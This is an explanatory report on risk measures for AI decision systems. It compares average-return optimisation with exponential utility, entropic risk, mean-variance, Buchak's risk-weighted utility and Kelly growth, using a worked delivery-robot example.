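# Risk Measures for Reliable AI Decisions: Exponential Utility, Its Alternatives and the Cost of Caution

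## What a decision system optimises, and how an average hides rare disasters

A risk measure is a rule that turns a plan's possible results and their probabilities into a single number. Most automated decision systems rank plans by the average result. This works well unless one of the possible results is a disaster, because a small enough chance of disaster barely moves the average. The system will then accept that chance in return for slightly better performance the rest of the time. A risk measure that gives extra weight to bad results makes the system more cautious but somewhat lowers its average performance. Banks and their regulators use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against losses. Risk measures can also be used in planning and in reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act by trial, error and reward. In these fields, the most established risk measure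 comes from exponential utility, a score in which each further unit of loss counts more than the last.

### One robot, two routes

For example, a delivery robot starts at a depot with a parcel. It can cross a loading yard in 20 minutes or go around through a corridor in 40. It earns 120 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for every minute of travel. In the yard, there is a 1% chance that a forklift hits and damages the robot, which brings the trip's total to -1,000 points.

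The standard model for a problem like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (at the depot, in the yard, in the corridor, delivered, wrecked), the actions available in each state, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the chance of a collision in the yard is the same however the robot got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot's only real choice is between two actions at the depot, so it has two policies.

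The return is the total reward collected over one run. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) calls it the cornerstone of reinforcement learning. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up, but the robot example does not depend on this. The return is random because the same policy can produce different results on different runs. Plan A, the yard route, returns 100 with probability 0.99 and -1,000 with probability 0.01. Plan B, the corridor, returns 80 every time.

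To get the expected value, or average, multiply each possible return by its probability and add:

Plan A: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (-1,000) = 99 - 10 = 89

Plan B: 80

A risk-neutral system, meaning one that judges a policy by its average return alone, therefore sends the robot through the yard. The possible disaster lowers the yard's average by only 10 points, about as much as a ten-minute delay would. No trip returns the average of 89, since the robot either makes 100 or loses 1,000. The corridor would have the better average only if the chance of a collision rose above about 1.8% or the loss exceeded 1,900. Below those thresholds the system chooses the yard, even if the robot's owner could not survive the loss.

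### Why the average is the usual target

Richard Bellman first formulated Markov decision processes (MDPs) in the 1950s, and the classical aim since then has been to maximise expected reward (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*). In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) describe expected cumulative reward as still the conventional objective of reinforcement learning, and say it leaves policies open to rare, catastrophic events in fields such as healthcare and driving.

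Much of the reason is computational. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a long problem breaks into single steps. If V(s) is the best average return obtainable from state s onwards, r the immediate reward and p the probability of the next state s′, then

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation, and solving it backwards from the end is called dynamic programming. Counting points from the whole trip, the yard is worth 89 to the robot and the corridor is worth 80. The depot is worth the larger of the two, so the best action there is "take the yard". The computer stores one number per state, however long the problem is. Few other summaries of the return allow this. Marthe and colleagues proved that, when the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the "generalised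 means", which are the plain average and the exponential-utility family. This largely explains why exponential utility appears so often in this subject.

There is also a more philosophical reason. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which this holds. Preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of rational choice from the 1940s, plus a fifth about how a preference between two histories changes when the same step is added before both.

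Some cautious preferences fail the test. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. Suppose the goal is to maximise the average total minus a penalty for variance, a measure of spread. Always adding 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Adding the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, which is better if the penalty exceeds 2 points per unit of variance. But a policy that looks only at the current state can't do this unless the state records the first number. Without that record, no reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce this goal, but adding the record to the state fixes the problem.

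Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a rational agent maximises the average of *some* utility, but the utility of 200 points need not be twice the utility of 100. An agent can therefore satisfy all four axioms and still be very cautious about points.

The average is good enough for much of what people automate. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) gives manufacturing and recommender systems as examples with little uncertainty or no possible catastrophe. The average is also a better guide when a decision is repeated many times. Over 10,000 trips, the yard route earns about 890,000 points, even with about a hundred wrecks, while the corridor earns 800,000. An owner who can pay for the wrecks as they come should probably prefer the yard.

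### The one-in-a-million lottery

*Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) shows the weakness of the average with a lottery that takes place only once. The lottery pays two million times the stake with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise the stake is lost. The average payout is twice the stake, so a system that maximises the average bets everything it has, and in 999,999 cases out of a million it ends up with nothing.

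Here the rare event is good and makes up the whole average, whereas in Plan A the rare event is bad and barely changes the average. In both cases, the average multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability, however extreme either is, so a one-in-a-million chance of two million counts exactly as much as a certain 2.

Most people do not choose this way. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give a less extreme example with two lotteries, one paying 1,000 with probability 0.05 and the other paying 50 for certain. Both pay 50 on average, but most people take the certain 50. A risk-neutral system is indifferent between them, and it would choose the gamble if the prize rose from 1,000 to 1,001.

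### Giving up some average for a better tail

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) gives a general definition of a risk measure as a function that takes a random quantity and an attitude to risk and returns a number. The meaning of "risk" then depends on the measure chosen. In finance the number is usually an amount of capital. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, define the risk of a position as the money one would have to add to make it acceptable, so a high number is bad. For ranking policies, it is more convenient to reverse the sign so that higher is better.

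The crudest such score is the worst possible return, which is -1,000 for Plan A and 80 for Plan B. A gentler one is the average minus some multiple of the variance, which goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment. Plan A's variance is about 12,000. With a multiplier of 0.001, its score falls from 89 to about 77 and the robot chooses Plan B. With a multiplier of 0.0005, its score is about 83 and the robot still goes through the yard. The choice therefore depends on how strong a penalty somebody sets. Other measures use only the tail of the distribution, which contains the worst outcomes; the common ones are value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR). A risk measure can also favour rare good outcomes, as *R2L* (2025) points out.

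In finance, hedging strictly means buying something that pays out when another holding loses. In the looser sense used here for decision systems, a hedge is any choice that accepts a lower average for a better tail. Plan B is a hedge in this sense because its average return is 9 points lower than Plan A's, but it removes the 1% chance of losing 1,000. Economists use a related quantity called the risk premium, which is the gap between a gamble's average and its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 2013, a reprint of a 1964 paper) also calls it the insurance premium. Any system that prefers Plan B values Plan A at less than 80, so its risk premium for Plan A is more than 9 points.

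In Rigter's medical example, an aggressive treatment may work best for most patients but seriously harm a few, so a doctor may reasonably prefer a milder one that is slightly worse for the majority. He suggests it might be even better to let each patient choose. Whoever bears the loss should decide how much caution to take. His other example is a self-driving car. Passengers and regulators will take little comfort from hearing that it usually avoids crashes, and they may accept a slower car that drives cautiously even in unlikely situations.

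### Chance, ignorance and the unmodelled

So far we have assumed that the 1% is known exactly. The only uncertainty left is whether this particular trip will end under a forklift, which is a matter of chance. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not reduce it.

In practice the 1% is an estimate, perhaps from two collisions in 200 crossings. A true rate of 0.5% could easily have produced that record, and so could a rate of 2.5%, with somewhat more luck. Plan A averages 94.5 at 0.5% but 72.5 at 2.5%, which is worse than Plan B even for a system with no aversion to risk. This ignorance of the true probabilities is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data does reduce it. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the unknown transition probabilities as random quantities and applies a risk measure to the result. Another approach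 is to list the models that seem plausible and plan for the worst of them. Rigter notes that the usual form of this worst-case planning still uses the average return under each model, so it guards against an error in the 1% estimate but not against an unlucky trip.

A model can also leave out events that nobody thought to include. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, calls these "unknown unknowns", in contrast to the uncertainties about which a computer can reason explicitly. The robot's model has two possible outcomes for a trip through the yard and only one for a trip down the corridor. If the corridor floods, the return may not be the 80 that the model treats as certain. A score computed from the modelled returns gives no weight to a missing one, and making the robot more cautious does not help, because caution only changes the weights on returns already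 in the model.

Finance faced a similar problem in the banking crisis of 2007–2009. The Turner Review, a British regulatory report on the crisis, criticised reliance on a single probability model built from past observations. It also raised the issue of Knightian uncertainty, which Föllmer and Weber describe as situations where probabilities are unavailable or even meaningless.

### Where the methods came from

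Accounts of risk aversion usually start with Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and the St. Petersburg paradox, a game with an infinite average payout that hardly anyone would pay much to play. In the 1960s Pratt and Kenneth Arrow gave economists a way to measure the risk aversion expressed by a utility function, based on how sharply the function bends. For exponential utility, this measure is the same at every level of wealth and equals β, the parameter that sets the degree of caution. Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied this constant risk aversion to sequential decisions in 1972, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, with one procedure for processes that end after a finite time and another for those that continue indefinitely. The title gave the field its name, and according to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean this one criterion.

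Finance developed its risk measures separately. VaR was already the standard tool there, but it can penalise diversification and does not measure how large losses beyond its threshold could be. In response, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four properties that a sound measure should have, and a large mathematical theory grew from them.

Machine learning researchers drew on both lines of work. Heger wrote on risk in reinforcement learning in 1994, Borkar worked on learning with exponential utility in 2002, and by 2015 groups around Tamar and Chow were training systems on CVaR. From 2017 Bellemare and others developed distributional reinforcement learning, in which the system learns the whole distribution of returns and can then apply a risk measure to it. Notation still varies between papers. Jonnalagadda and colleagues give a cautious agent a negative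 β, whereas this report uses a positive value for caution. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use β for the discount factor and γ for the risk parameter. Copying a formula from one paper into another without converting the notation can therefore make a cautious system risk-seeking.

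## Deciding whether a hedge is needed

Taking the corridor lowers the robot owner's average return by 9 points per trip. The description of a single trip isn't enough to decide whether this loss is worth accepting, because that depends on how many trips there will be, how a wreck affects later trips, and whether robots fail separately or together.

### A thousand separate trips

Hedging mostly wastes reward if the owner runs 1,000 trips, can pay for every wreck, and collisions happen independently. Plan A then totals 89,000 on average and Plan B totals 80,000. Each wreck replaces a gain of 100 with a loss of 1,000, so Plan A's total is 100,000 minus 1,100 per wreck. It falls behind Plan B only with 19 or more wrecks. The expected number is 10, and the chance of 19 or more is about 0.7%. Even with 19 wrecks, Plan A would total 79,100, only 900 less than Plan B.

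By the law of large numbers, the average result per trip settles near its expected value of 89 over many independent trips. The standard deviation of the total, a measure of its spread, grows only with the square root of the number of trips, from 109 points for one trip to about 3,500 for 1,000. Plan A's lead grows faster, in proportion to the number of trips, from 9 points to 9,000.

A few dozen trips don't count as "many", though. Over 54 trips, one wreck is enough to put Plan A behind, and the chance of at least one is about 42%, compared with 1% for a single trip. Plan A is therefore more likely to turn out to be the worse choice over a few dozen trips than over one.

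### When a wreck ends the deliveries

If a wreck puts the owner out of business, the chance of surviving 1,000 trips through the yard is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a delivery robot with almost the same two averages, but on each trip by the direct route there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd permanently destroys the robot. The paper calls a reward process ergodic when the average over many robots at one moment equals the average over one robot's long life. A state the robot can't leave, such as destruction, can make those averages differ.

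The plain average handles the risk of ruin well here, without a separate risk measure, as long as the planner takes it over all 1,000 trips. A robot that always uses the yard makes about 99 deliveries before its wreck, for an average total of roughly 8,900 points, while one that always uses the corridor earns 80,000.

The planner can also choose a route before each trip. The yard gains 9 points now but carries a 1% risk of losing all future points. A risk-neutral planner would take it only when the future is worth less than 900 points, which means taking the corridor for the first 989 trips and the yard for the last 11.

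Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, found the same pattern in a more general model. In one example, a risk-neutral agent could take a certain gain of 1 point or a gamble that won 24 or lost 30, with an average gain of 5.1. An agent that fell to zero stayed there. The best policy was to take the certain point whenever a single loss could bring the agent to zero. When both options lost points on average, the best policy near zero was to gamble, because the safe option only led to ruin more slowly. Accounting correctly for ruin can therefore make an agent reckless as well as cautious.

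All this depends on the model including the fact that a wreck ends the robot's future trips. A designer who scores each trip separately in effect assumes that every wrecked robot is replaced. Heavy discounting causes a similar problem. If the designer discounts rewards by more than about 8% per trip, the yard looks better on every trip, even with no limit on the number of future trips.

### When a thousand copies fail together

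Now suppose 1,000 robots each make one trip on the same morning, all with the same obstacle detector. The 1% is now the chance of a condition, perhaps an unusual angle of sunlight, that blinds every detector at once. The fleet then earns 100,000 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000,000 with probability 0.01. The average is still 89,000, but all the trips succeed or fail together, so the fleet faces Plan A's gamble once, at a thousand times the size.

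Partial dependence is enough to cause trouble. If σ is the standard deviation of one robot's return and ρ the correlation between any two robots, the standard deviation of the average return over n robots is

σ √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

As n grows, this shrinks towards σ√ρ but never below it. With ρ = 0.1, the total for 1,000 robots has a standard deviation of about 35,000, which is ten times the figure for independent outcomes and far more than Plan A's lead of 9,000.

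Timing matters too. An owner who sends out the same robots one after another can stop after the first few wrecks and look for the cause, which is impossible if they all leave at once.

### The objection that the reward already covers it

A critic can accept all of this and still argue that a risk measure is unnecessary. If -1,000 understates how bad a wreck is, the designer should enter the correct number. Once the loss exceeds 1,900, even a risk-neutral robot takes the corridor. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a rational agent's utilities already reflect all of its caution. If the reward is a true utility, adding a risk measure counts the severity of the disaster twice.

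In theory, this is hard to fault unless one rejects the theorem's axioms. In practice, though, rewards are rarely true utilities. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* describes the usual method, in which designers write an objective function that trades off goals such as speed, fuel use and accidents, then program or train the system to maximise its expected value. The units are usually money, time or points. The designers who set the robot's points did not check that losing 1,000 is exactly ten times as bad as gaining 100 is good.

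Applying exponential utility to those points is one way to repair them, and it is itself an expected-utility calculation. But it can't account for a harm the designer forgot to include, such as a collision injuring a forklift driver.

### Buchak's case for caution in its own right

Some philosophers go further and reject the theorem's account of rationality. Thoma gives the example of a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Each life counts the same, however many are saved, so the gamble has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives to 1. Thoma expects that many people would still choose the certain rescue, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in doing so.

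The philosopher Lara Buchak built a theory that permits this choice, called risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(at least uⱼ)) × (uⱼ − uⱼ₋₁)

where u₁ is the worst utility and the sum runs upwards from the second worst. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because improvements that may not arrive count for less. For the robot, with points as true utilities, Plan A scores -1,000 + 0.99² × 1,100 = 78.1. Plan B scores 80, so the cautious agent takes the corridor.

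Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, describes the best-known evidence for such a theory, the Allais paradox. The paradox uses three prizes (Bad, OK and Good) and four lotteries.

| Lottery | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | OK | OK | OK |
| L2 | OK | Good | Bad |
| L3 | Bad | OK | OK |
| L4 | Bad | Good | Bad |

A reasonable person might prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Expected utility can't account for both preferences, whatever utilities we assign, because the first requires 0.11 u(OK) to exceed 0.10 u(Good) + 0.01 u(Bad) and the second requires the opposite. Buchak's formula can account for both. For example, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Bad, OK and Good, L1 has a value of 1 and L2 has 0.9901, while L4 has 0.02 and L3 has 0.0121.

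The standard answer comes from the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. It says that adding the same third possibility, with the same probability, to two gambles must not change which one an agent prefers. L1 and L2 give the same prize in the 89% column, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column the two choices are identical, so a consistent agent should choose the same way in both. The usual defence of the axiom, which *On The Independence Axiom* summarises, is that anyone who violates it can be used as a money pump.

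The numbers above are enough to build one. An agent holding L2 pays a tiny fee to exchange it for L1. She then learns whether the 89% event has occurred. If it has, she gets OK, which L2 would have given her without the fee. If it has not, L1 is worth 1 to her, while L2 has become a 10-in-11 chance of Good and scores 1.65, so she pays a second fee to swap back. Either way, she would have done better to keep L2.

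Buchak replies that this traps only a naive agent, who takes the best-looking step at each moment. A resolute agent avoids the trap by making a plan at the start and keeping to it. A sophisticated agent predicts her own later choices, but she may then pay to avoid learning something, which also looks odd. Buchak argues that paying is not irrational, because the cheaper sequence of choices was never open to her. Briggs finds drawbacks on both sides.

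For someone building an AI system, the dispute matters mainly when the reward measures what people actually care about, as it may when it is counted in lives. Both sides can agree that the system should be cautious when the reward is only a number of points.

### Samuelson's colleague

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson argued against the idea that any good bet becomes acceptable with enough repetition, which the case of 1,000 independent trips may suggest. He recalls in *Risk and Uncertainty* that he offered his lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such tosses. Together, 100 tosses would earn $5,000 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of an overall loss.

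Samuelson proved that this pair of answers is inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to. The colleague would refuse the hundredth toss whatever had happened before. The ninety-ninth is then effectively the last, so he would refuse that too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier toss, back to the first.

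The colleague had considered the probability of losing but ignored the size of the possible loss, which had grown from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for 100 tosses, each risking $1 to win $2, which would have divided the risk instead of adding to it. An insurer likewise doubles its largest possible loss by covering twice as many ships. It can divide the risk by taking on more owners, since doubling their number halves each owner's share.

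Samuelson's result depends heavily on the condition about wealth. He warned in his last footnote that someone who would take the single toss when richer might accept a long series. Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that accepting a series of good bets while refusing each one alone is consistent with expected utility.

Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* considers a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured refuses the gamble until it can take more than 2,540 of them together. An agent with logarithmic utility refuses until it can take about 5,060. An agent with exponential utility never accepts, however many it can take, because its attitude to a bet does not depend on what it has already won or lost.

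Buchak's theory supports the colleague's position. With r(p) = p² and money as utility, one toss scores -25, but a package of three or more is worth taking. The robot's choice follows the same pattern. Judged as a package, 22 trips through the yard score just below 22 along the corridor, but 23 through the yard score just above 23 along the corridor.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, uses this to argue against Buchak. Everyone faces a long series of risky choices, so a resolute agent who plans for the whole series will act almost as expected utility recommends, and the special caution disappears from everyday decisions. Wilkinson replies that the caution remains in rare choices with very high stakes, where it matters most. For example, few later decisions are large enough to average out the risk of starting a war.

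### When stakes grow with wealth

The robot earns 100 points for a clean trip no matter how many deliveries it has made. But when an investor reinvests everything, each result multiplies the last, so the average can be misleading even with independent bets and unlimited time.

A coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. A gambler starts with $100 and bets a fixed fraction f of their wealth on heads at every toss. Betting everything gives the highest average wealth, which grows by 20% a toss, but a single tail leaves the gambler with nothing. After ten tosses, average wealth is $619, and the gambler has a 0.6% chance of having any money left.

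Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed maximising the long-run growth rate instead:

G(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

Setting the slope to zero gives f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the gambler should stake a fifth of their wealth each time. Wealth then typically grows by about 2% a toss. A typical run of 300 tosses, with 180 heads, turns $100 into about $42,000. Staking 40% raises the growth in expected wealth to 8% a toss, but the same run turns the $100 into about $48.

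Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms of wealth add up from one bet to the next, so the law of large numbers applies to them and not to wealth itself. This reason doesn't depend on how the gambler feels about money. He also described the opposite case, in which a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should maximise his average winnings, and the owner of the robots in the first example should likewise maximise the average. Kelly conceded that if the game ends after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against being rich.

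Standard learning algorithms can fail at this kind of game. Baumann and colleagues describe a fair coin that adds 50% to the player's stake or takes away 40%. If the player stakes everything on every toss, average wealth grows by 5% per toss, while the most likely wealth shrinks by about 5%. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning method, learned to hold some wealth back but still lost money overall. One remedy, from *Beyond expected value* (2025), adds the growth rate of a single run to the learning objective. An agent trained this way learned a winning strategy for the coin game. Baumann and colleagues note, however, that this and similar remedies have so far worked only in fairly simple environments.

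### Who is counting the trips

The same decision can be a single gamble for one person and one of thousands for another. The owner of a self-driving car may face a given kind of emergency once in a lifetime, while its manufacturer sets the response for every such emergency in the fleet. Thoma argues that caution can be reasonable for the owner and unreasonable for the manufacturer. If each rescue is a choice between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving three, then always taking the gamble over 100 independent rescues saves 150 people on average. The chance that it saves fewer than the 100 saved by the certain option is below 0.5%. The argument depends on Thoma's assumption that the outcomes are independent, which may not hold for copies of one program.

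A good overall result also does not compensate the people who lose. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* treats the choice of risk attitude as a matter between users, developers and society, and notes that a reckless system can also expose its developer to legal and reputational harm.

Before giving up expected payoff for caution, it helps to check that the alternative is safer. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) gives a test that needs no probabilities. If the alternative's payoffs all lie within the range of the other plan's payoffs in the situations where the two plans rank differently, greater risk aversion can only make the alternative more attractive. Plan B passes because its payoff of 80 lies between the other plan's payoffs of -1,000 and 100. It would fail if a flood in the corridor could lose the robot 1,200 points while the yard stayed open, and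 more caution might then favor either plan.

For a decision like the robot's, the checks come down to four questions:

- Can the system carry on after the bad outcome? If not, include the lost future in the model before adding a risk measure, because the average may then choose the safe plan anyway.
- How often will the same party face the choice, and do the stakes stay fixed? Hundreds of affordable, fixed-size repetitions favour the average. Stakes that grow with wealth call for the growth rate.
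- Could one cause produce many failures at once? If so, count the whole fleet as one gamble and ask whether anyone could pay for the worst day.
- Who bears the loss, and did they agree to the gamble? An operator who keeps the gains while others take the damage is the wrong person to decide that the average is good enough.

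## How exponential utility penalises bad outcomes

An owner who decides to hedge still has to judge how much average return the protection is worth, and whether nine points a trip is too much to give up. With exponential utility, the owner can work this out by converting each possible return into a utility, averaging the utilities, and converting the average back into points.

The utility of a return x is

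u(x) = -exp(-βx)

where exp(y) means e to the power y, and β, measured per point of reward, sets the degree of caution. The utility is always negative and climbs towards zero as the return grows. With β = 0.001, falling from 100 points to 0 costs 0.095 units of utility, while falling from -900 to -1,000 costs 0.259. The same 100 points therefore count 2.7 times as much at the bottom of the scale.

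For Plan A at β = 0.001, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Apply the utility: u(100) = -0.9048 and u(-1,000) = -2.7183.
2. Average: 0.99 × (-0.9048) + 0.01 × (-2.7183) = -0.9230.
3. Invert: the sure return with a utility of -0.9230 is -ln(0.9230)/0.001, or about 80.2.

In general, the score of a random return X is

ρ(X) = -(1/β) ln E[exp(-βX)]

where E means the average. This is the entropic risk, and it is also the certainty equivalent of an agent with exponential utility. The name is a little unfortunate, because with this sign a higher "risk" is better.

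At β = 0.001, Plan A is worth 80.2, slightly more than the corridor's 80, so the robot still takes the yard. It switches to the corridor at about β = 0.00101. The yard's value falls to 61.4 at β = 0.002 and to -147 at β = 0.005, where the owner would give up 147 points to avoid sending the robot that way.

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, write the utility as (1 - exp(-βx))/β. This form only adds a constant and divides by a positive number, so it doesn't change any choice. As β shrinks to zero, the utility approaches x and the score approaches the plain average. For any positive β, the score can't exceed the average.

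At the other extreme, when β is large, the worst outcome dominates the average. If that outcome is x_min and has probability p, the score is close to x_min + ln(1/p)/β. For Plan A this gives -954 at β = 0.1 and -995 at β = 1, approaching the worst possible return of -1,000 as β grows. The probability affects the score only through the term ln(1/p)/β, which shrinks as β grows, so an extremely cautious agent hardly distinguishes a 1% chance of a wreck from a one-in-a-million chance.

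### Bad outcomes get extra weight

Baier and colleagues describe entropic risk as an exponential re-weighting of outcomes. The re-weighting multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(-βx), then rescales the results to add up to 1. An outcome's weight relative to the others doubles with every (ln 2)/β points of extra loss, which is 693 points at β = 0.001.

A wreck in the yard has a true probability of 1%, but exponential utility gives it 2.9% of the weight at β = 0.001, 8.4% at 0.002 and 71% at 0.005. At β = 0.005, the robot chooses almost as if a wreck were the normal result of a crossing.

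It would be natural to assume that the score is just the average under these new weights, but it isn't. At β = 0.001 the re-weighted average of Plan A is 67.6, well below 80.2. The link between them comes from calculus. If m(b) is the re-weighted average at caution b, then m(b) is the slope of -ln E[exp(-bX)] as b changes, so

ρ(X) = (1/β) × the integral of m(b) from b = 0 to b = β

The score is the average of the re-weighted averages as the caution setting rises from zero to β. For Plan A, these re-weighted averages start at 89 and end at 67.6. The weights can also be read as the agent guarding against an adversary who can distort the probabilities but is penalised for doing so.

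### Why variance is not enough

For small β, the score has a simple expansion:

ρ(X) = mean - (β/2) × variance + (β²/6) × third central moment - ...

The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and it is negative when the long tail is on the side of bad outcomes. Stopping the series after the variance term gives the mean-variance score from portfolio theory. This shorter formula is exact if returns are normally distributed, because all the later terms are then zero.

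Plan A's returns are nothing like a normal distribution. At β = 0.001 the variance takes off 6.0 points, leaving 83.0. The third term takes off another 2.2 and the fourth 0.6, and the smaller terms after that bring the total to 80.2. The gap widens quickly as β grows:

| β | Exact score of Plan A | Mean minus (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 80.2 | 83.0 |
| 0.002 | 61.4 | 77.0 |
| 0.005 | -147 | 59.1 |
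| 0.01 | -540 | 29.1 |

A designer who used the variance formula would keep the robot in the yard until β reached 0.0015, about 1.5 times the true switching point.

The variance also doesn't show whether a rare outcome is a disaster or a windfall. A plan that yields 78 points with probability 0.99 and 1,178 with probability 0.01 has the same mean (89) and variance as Plan A, so the short formula gives both plans a score of 83.0. The exact scores are 84.7 for the windfall plan and 80.2 for Plan A, and most people would probably agree with that order.

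Worse, the variance formula can penalise an improvement. Suppose the corridor, which gives a sure 80 points, instead gave 10,000 points in 1% of outcomes. No outcome would be worse than before, yet at β = 0.001 the mean-variance score would drop from 80 to -308 because the prize adds so much variance. Entropic risk would rise from 80 to 90. As Baier and colleagues point out, an agent that maximises entropic risk gains from a better chance of an extremely good outcome, even though this increases the variance.

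### What a sure amount can't change

Suppose the owner receives a fixed subsidy of c points per trip, whichever route the robot takes. Since exp(-β(X + c)) = exp(-βc) × exp(-βX), the constant factor comes out of the average, and the logarithm turns it into an added c:

ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c

Every plan's score rises by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. This is the defining property of exponential utility. It lets us split Plan A into a sure 100 points and a 1% chance of losing 1,100. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization with an application to insurance* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) shows that the lowest premium an insurer with exponential utility will accept is the entropic risk of the loss it takes on. With β = 0.001, the lowest premium for covering the wreck is 19.8 points, compared with an average loss of 11. Subtracting that premium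 from the sure 100 points gives Plan A the same score as before, 80.2.

The property holds in the other direction too. *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* (1987) records that, under mild regularity conditions, an agent whose choices never depend on a sure amount must have a utility that is either linear or exponential. The reason lies in the measure of risk aversion that Pratt and Arrow introduced:

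r(x) = -u″(x)/u′(x)

Here u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If adding the same sure amount to every outcome never changes the choice, r must equal the same number β everywhere. The slope is then proportional to exp(-βx), and integrating it gives an exponential, or a straight line if β is zero. Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA.

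An owner with exponential utility makes the same choice with 1,200 points in the bank or 12 million, but with other utilities the choice can depend on the balance. An owner with logarithmic utility and 1,200 points sends the robot along the corridor, because a wreck would leave only 200. With 2,000 points, the same owner chooses the yard.

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) describes investors poorly, because people usually take more risk as they get richer. It is convenient for a robot, though, because its software doesn't have to track how many points it has already won or lost.

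### Independent gambles add up

If X and Y are independent, the average of exp(-βX) × exp(-βY) is the product of the two averages. Taking logarithms gives

ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

A cautious agent can therefore judge one gamble without knowing what other, unrelated gambles it holds, and so can anyone modelling the agent. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) note in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that economists like CARA utility for this reason when they can't observe a person's wealth or other risks.

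They also proved that there are few alternatives. Suppose a score equals the outcome when the outcome is certain, never falls when outcomes improve, and adds up over independent gambles. For gambles with bounded outcomes, the score must then be a weighted average of entropic risks at different values of β, where β may be negative (risk-seeking), zero (the mean) or infinite (the worst or best outcome). Some of these averages describe an agent that buys both insurance and lottery tickets while ignoring unrelated risks.

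The result matters to anyone running several decision systems at once. Suppose one robot is risk-neutral and another has β = 0.002. The risk-neutral robot takes Plan A, which it values at 89, over a sure 88 points. The cautious robot takes a sure 62 points over an independent copy of Plan A, which it values at 61.4. Together they hold one Plan A and 62 points. If they had swapped choices, they would hold one Plan A and 88 points, which is 26 points better whatever happens in the yard. Mu and colleagues showed that an organisation can rule out such waste only if all its agents use the same score and that score is one of the additive ones.

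But additivity also means that an agent that rejects Plan A once will reject a thousand runs of it, even though the yard would almost certainly earn more points in total. At β = 0.002, a thousand independent trips through the yard are worth 1,000 × 61.4 = 61,400 points, compared with 80,000 for the corridor. An exponential-utility agent always meets the wealth condition in Samuelson's theorem.

The agent refuses because the weights raise the chance of a wreck from 1% to 8.4% on every trip, so it acts as if it expected about 84 wrecks in a thousand trips instead of 10. The true chance of 84 or more is around one in 10⁴⁸, which most people would ignore. Under exponential utility, the possibility still affects the decision because each further wreck multiplies the harm by exp(0.002 × 1,100), or about nine.

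Splitting the gamble among more owners does help. If two partners, each with β = 0.002, share Plan A equally, each faces a return of 50 or -500, which is worth 40.1 to them. A half share of the corridor plan is worth 40, so together they choose Plan A, although either would refuse it alone. In general, n equal partners act like one owner whose β is n times smaller.

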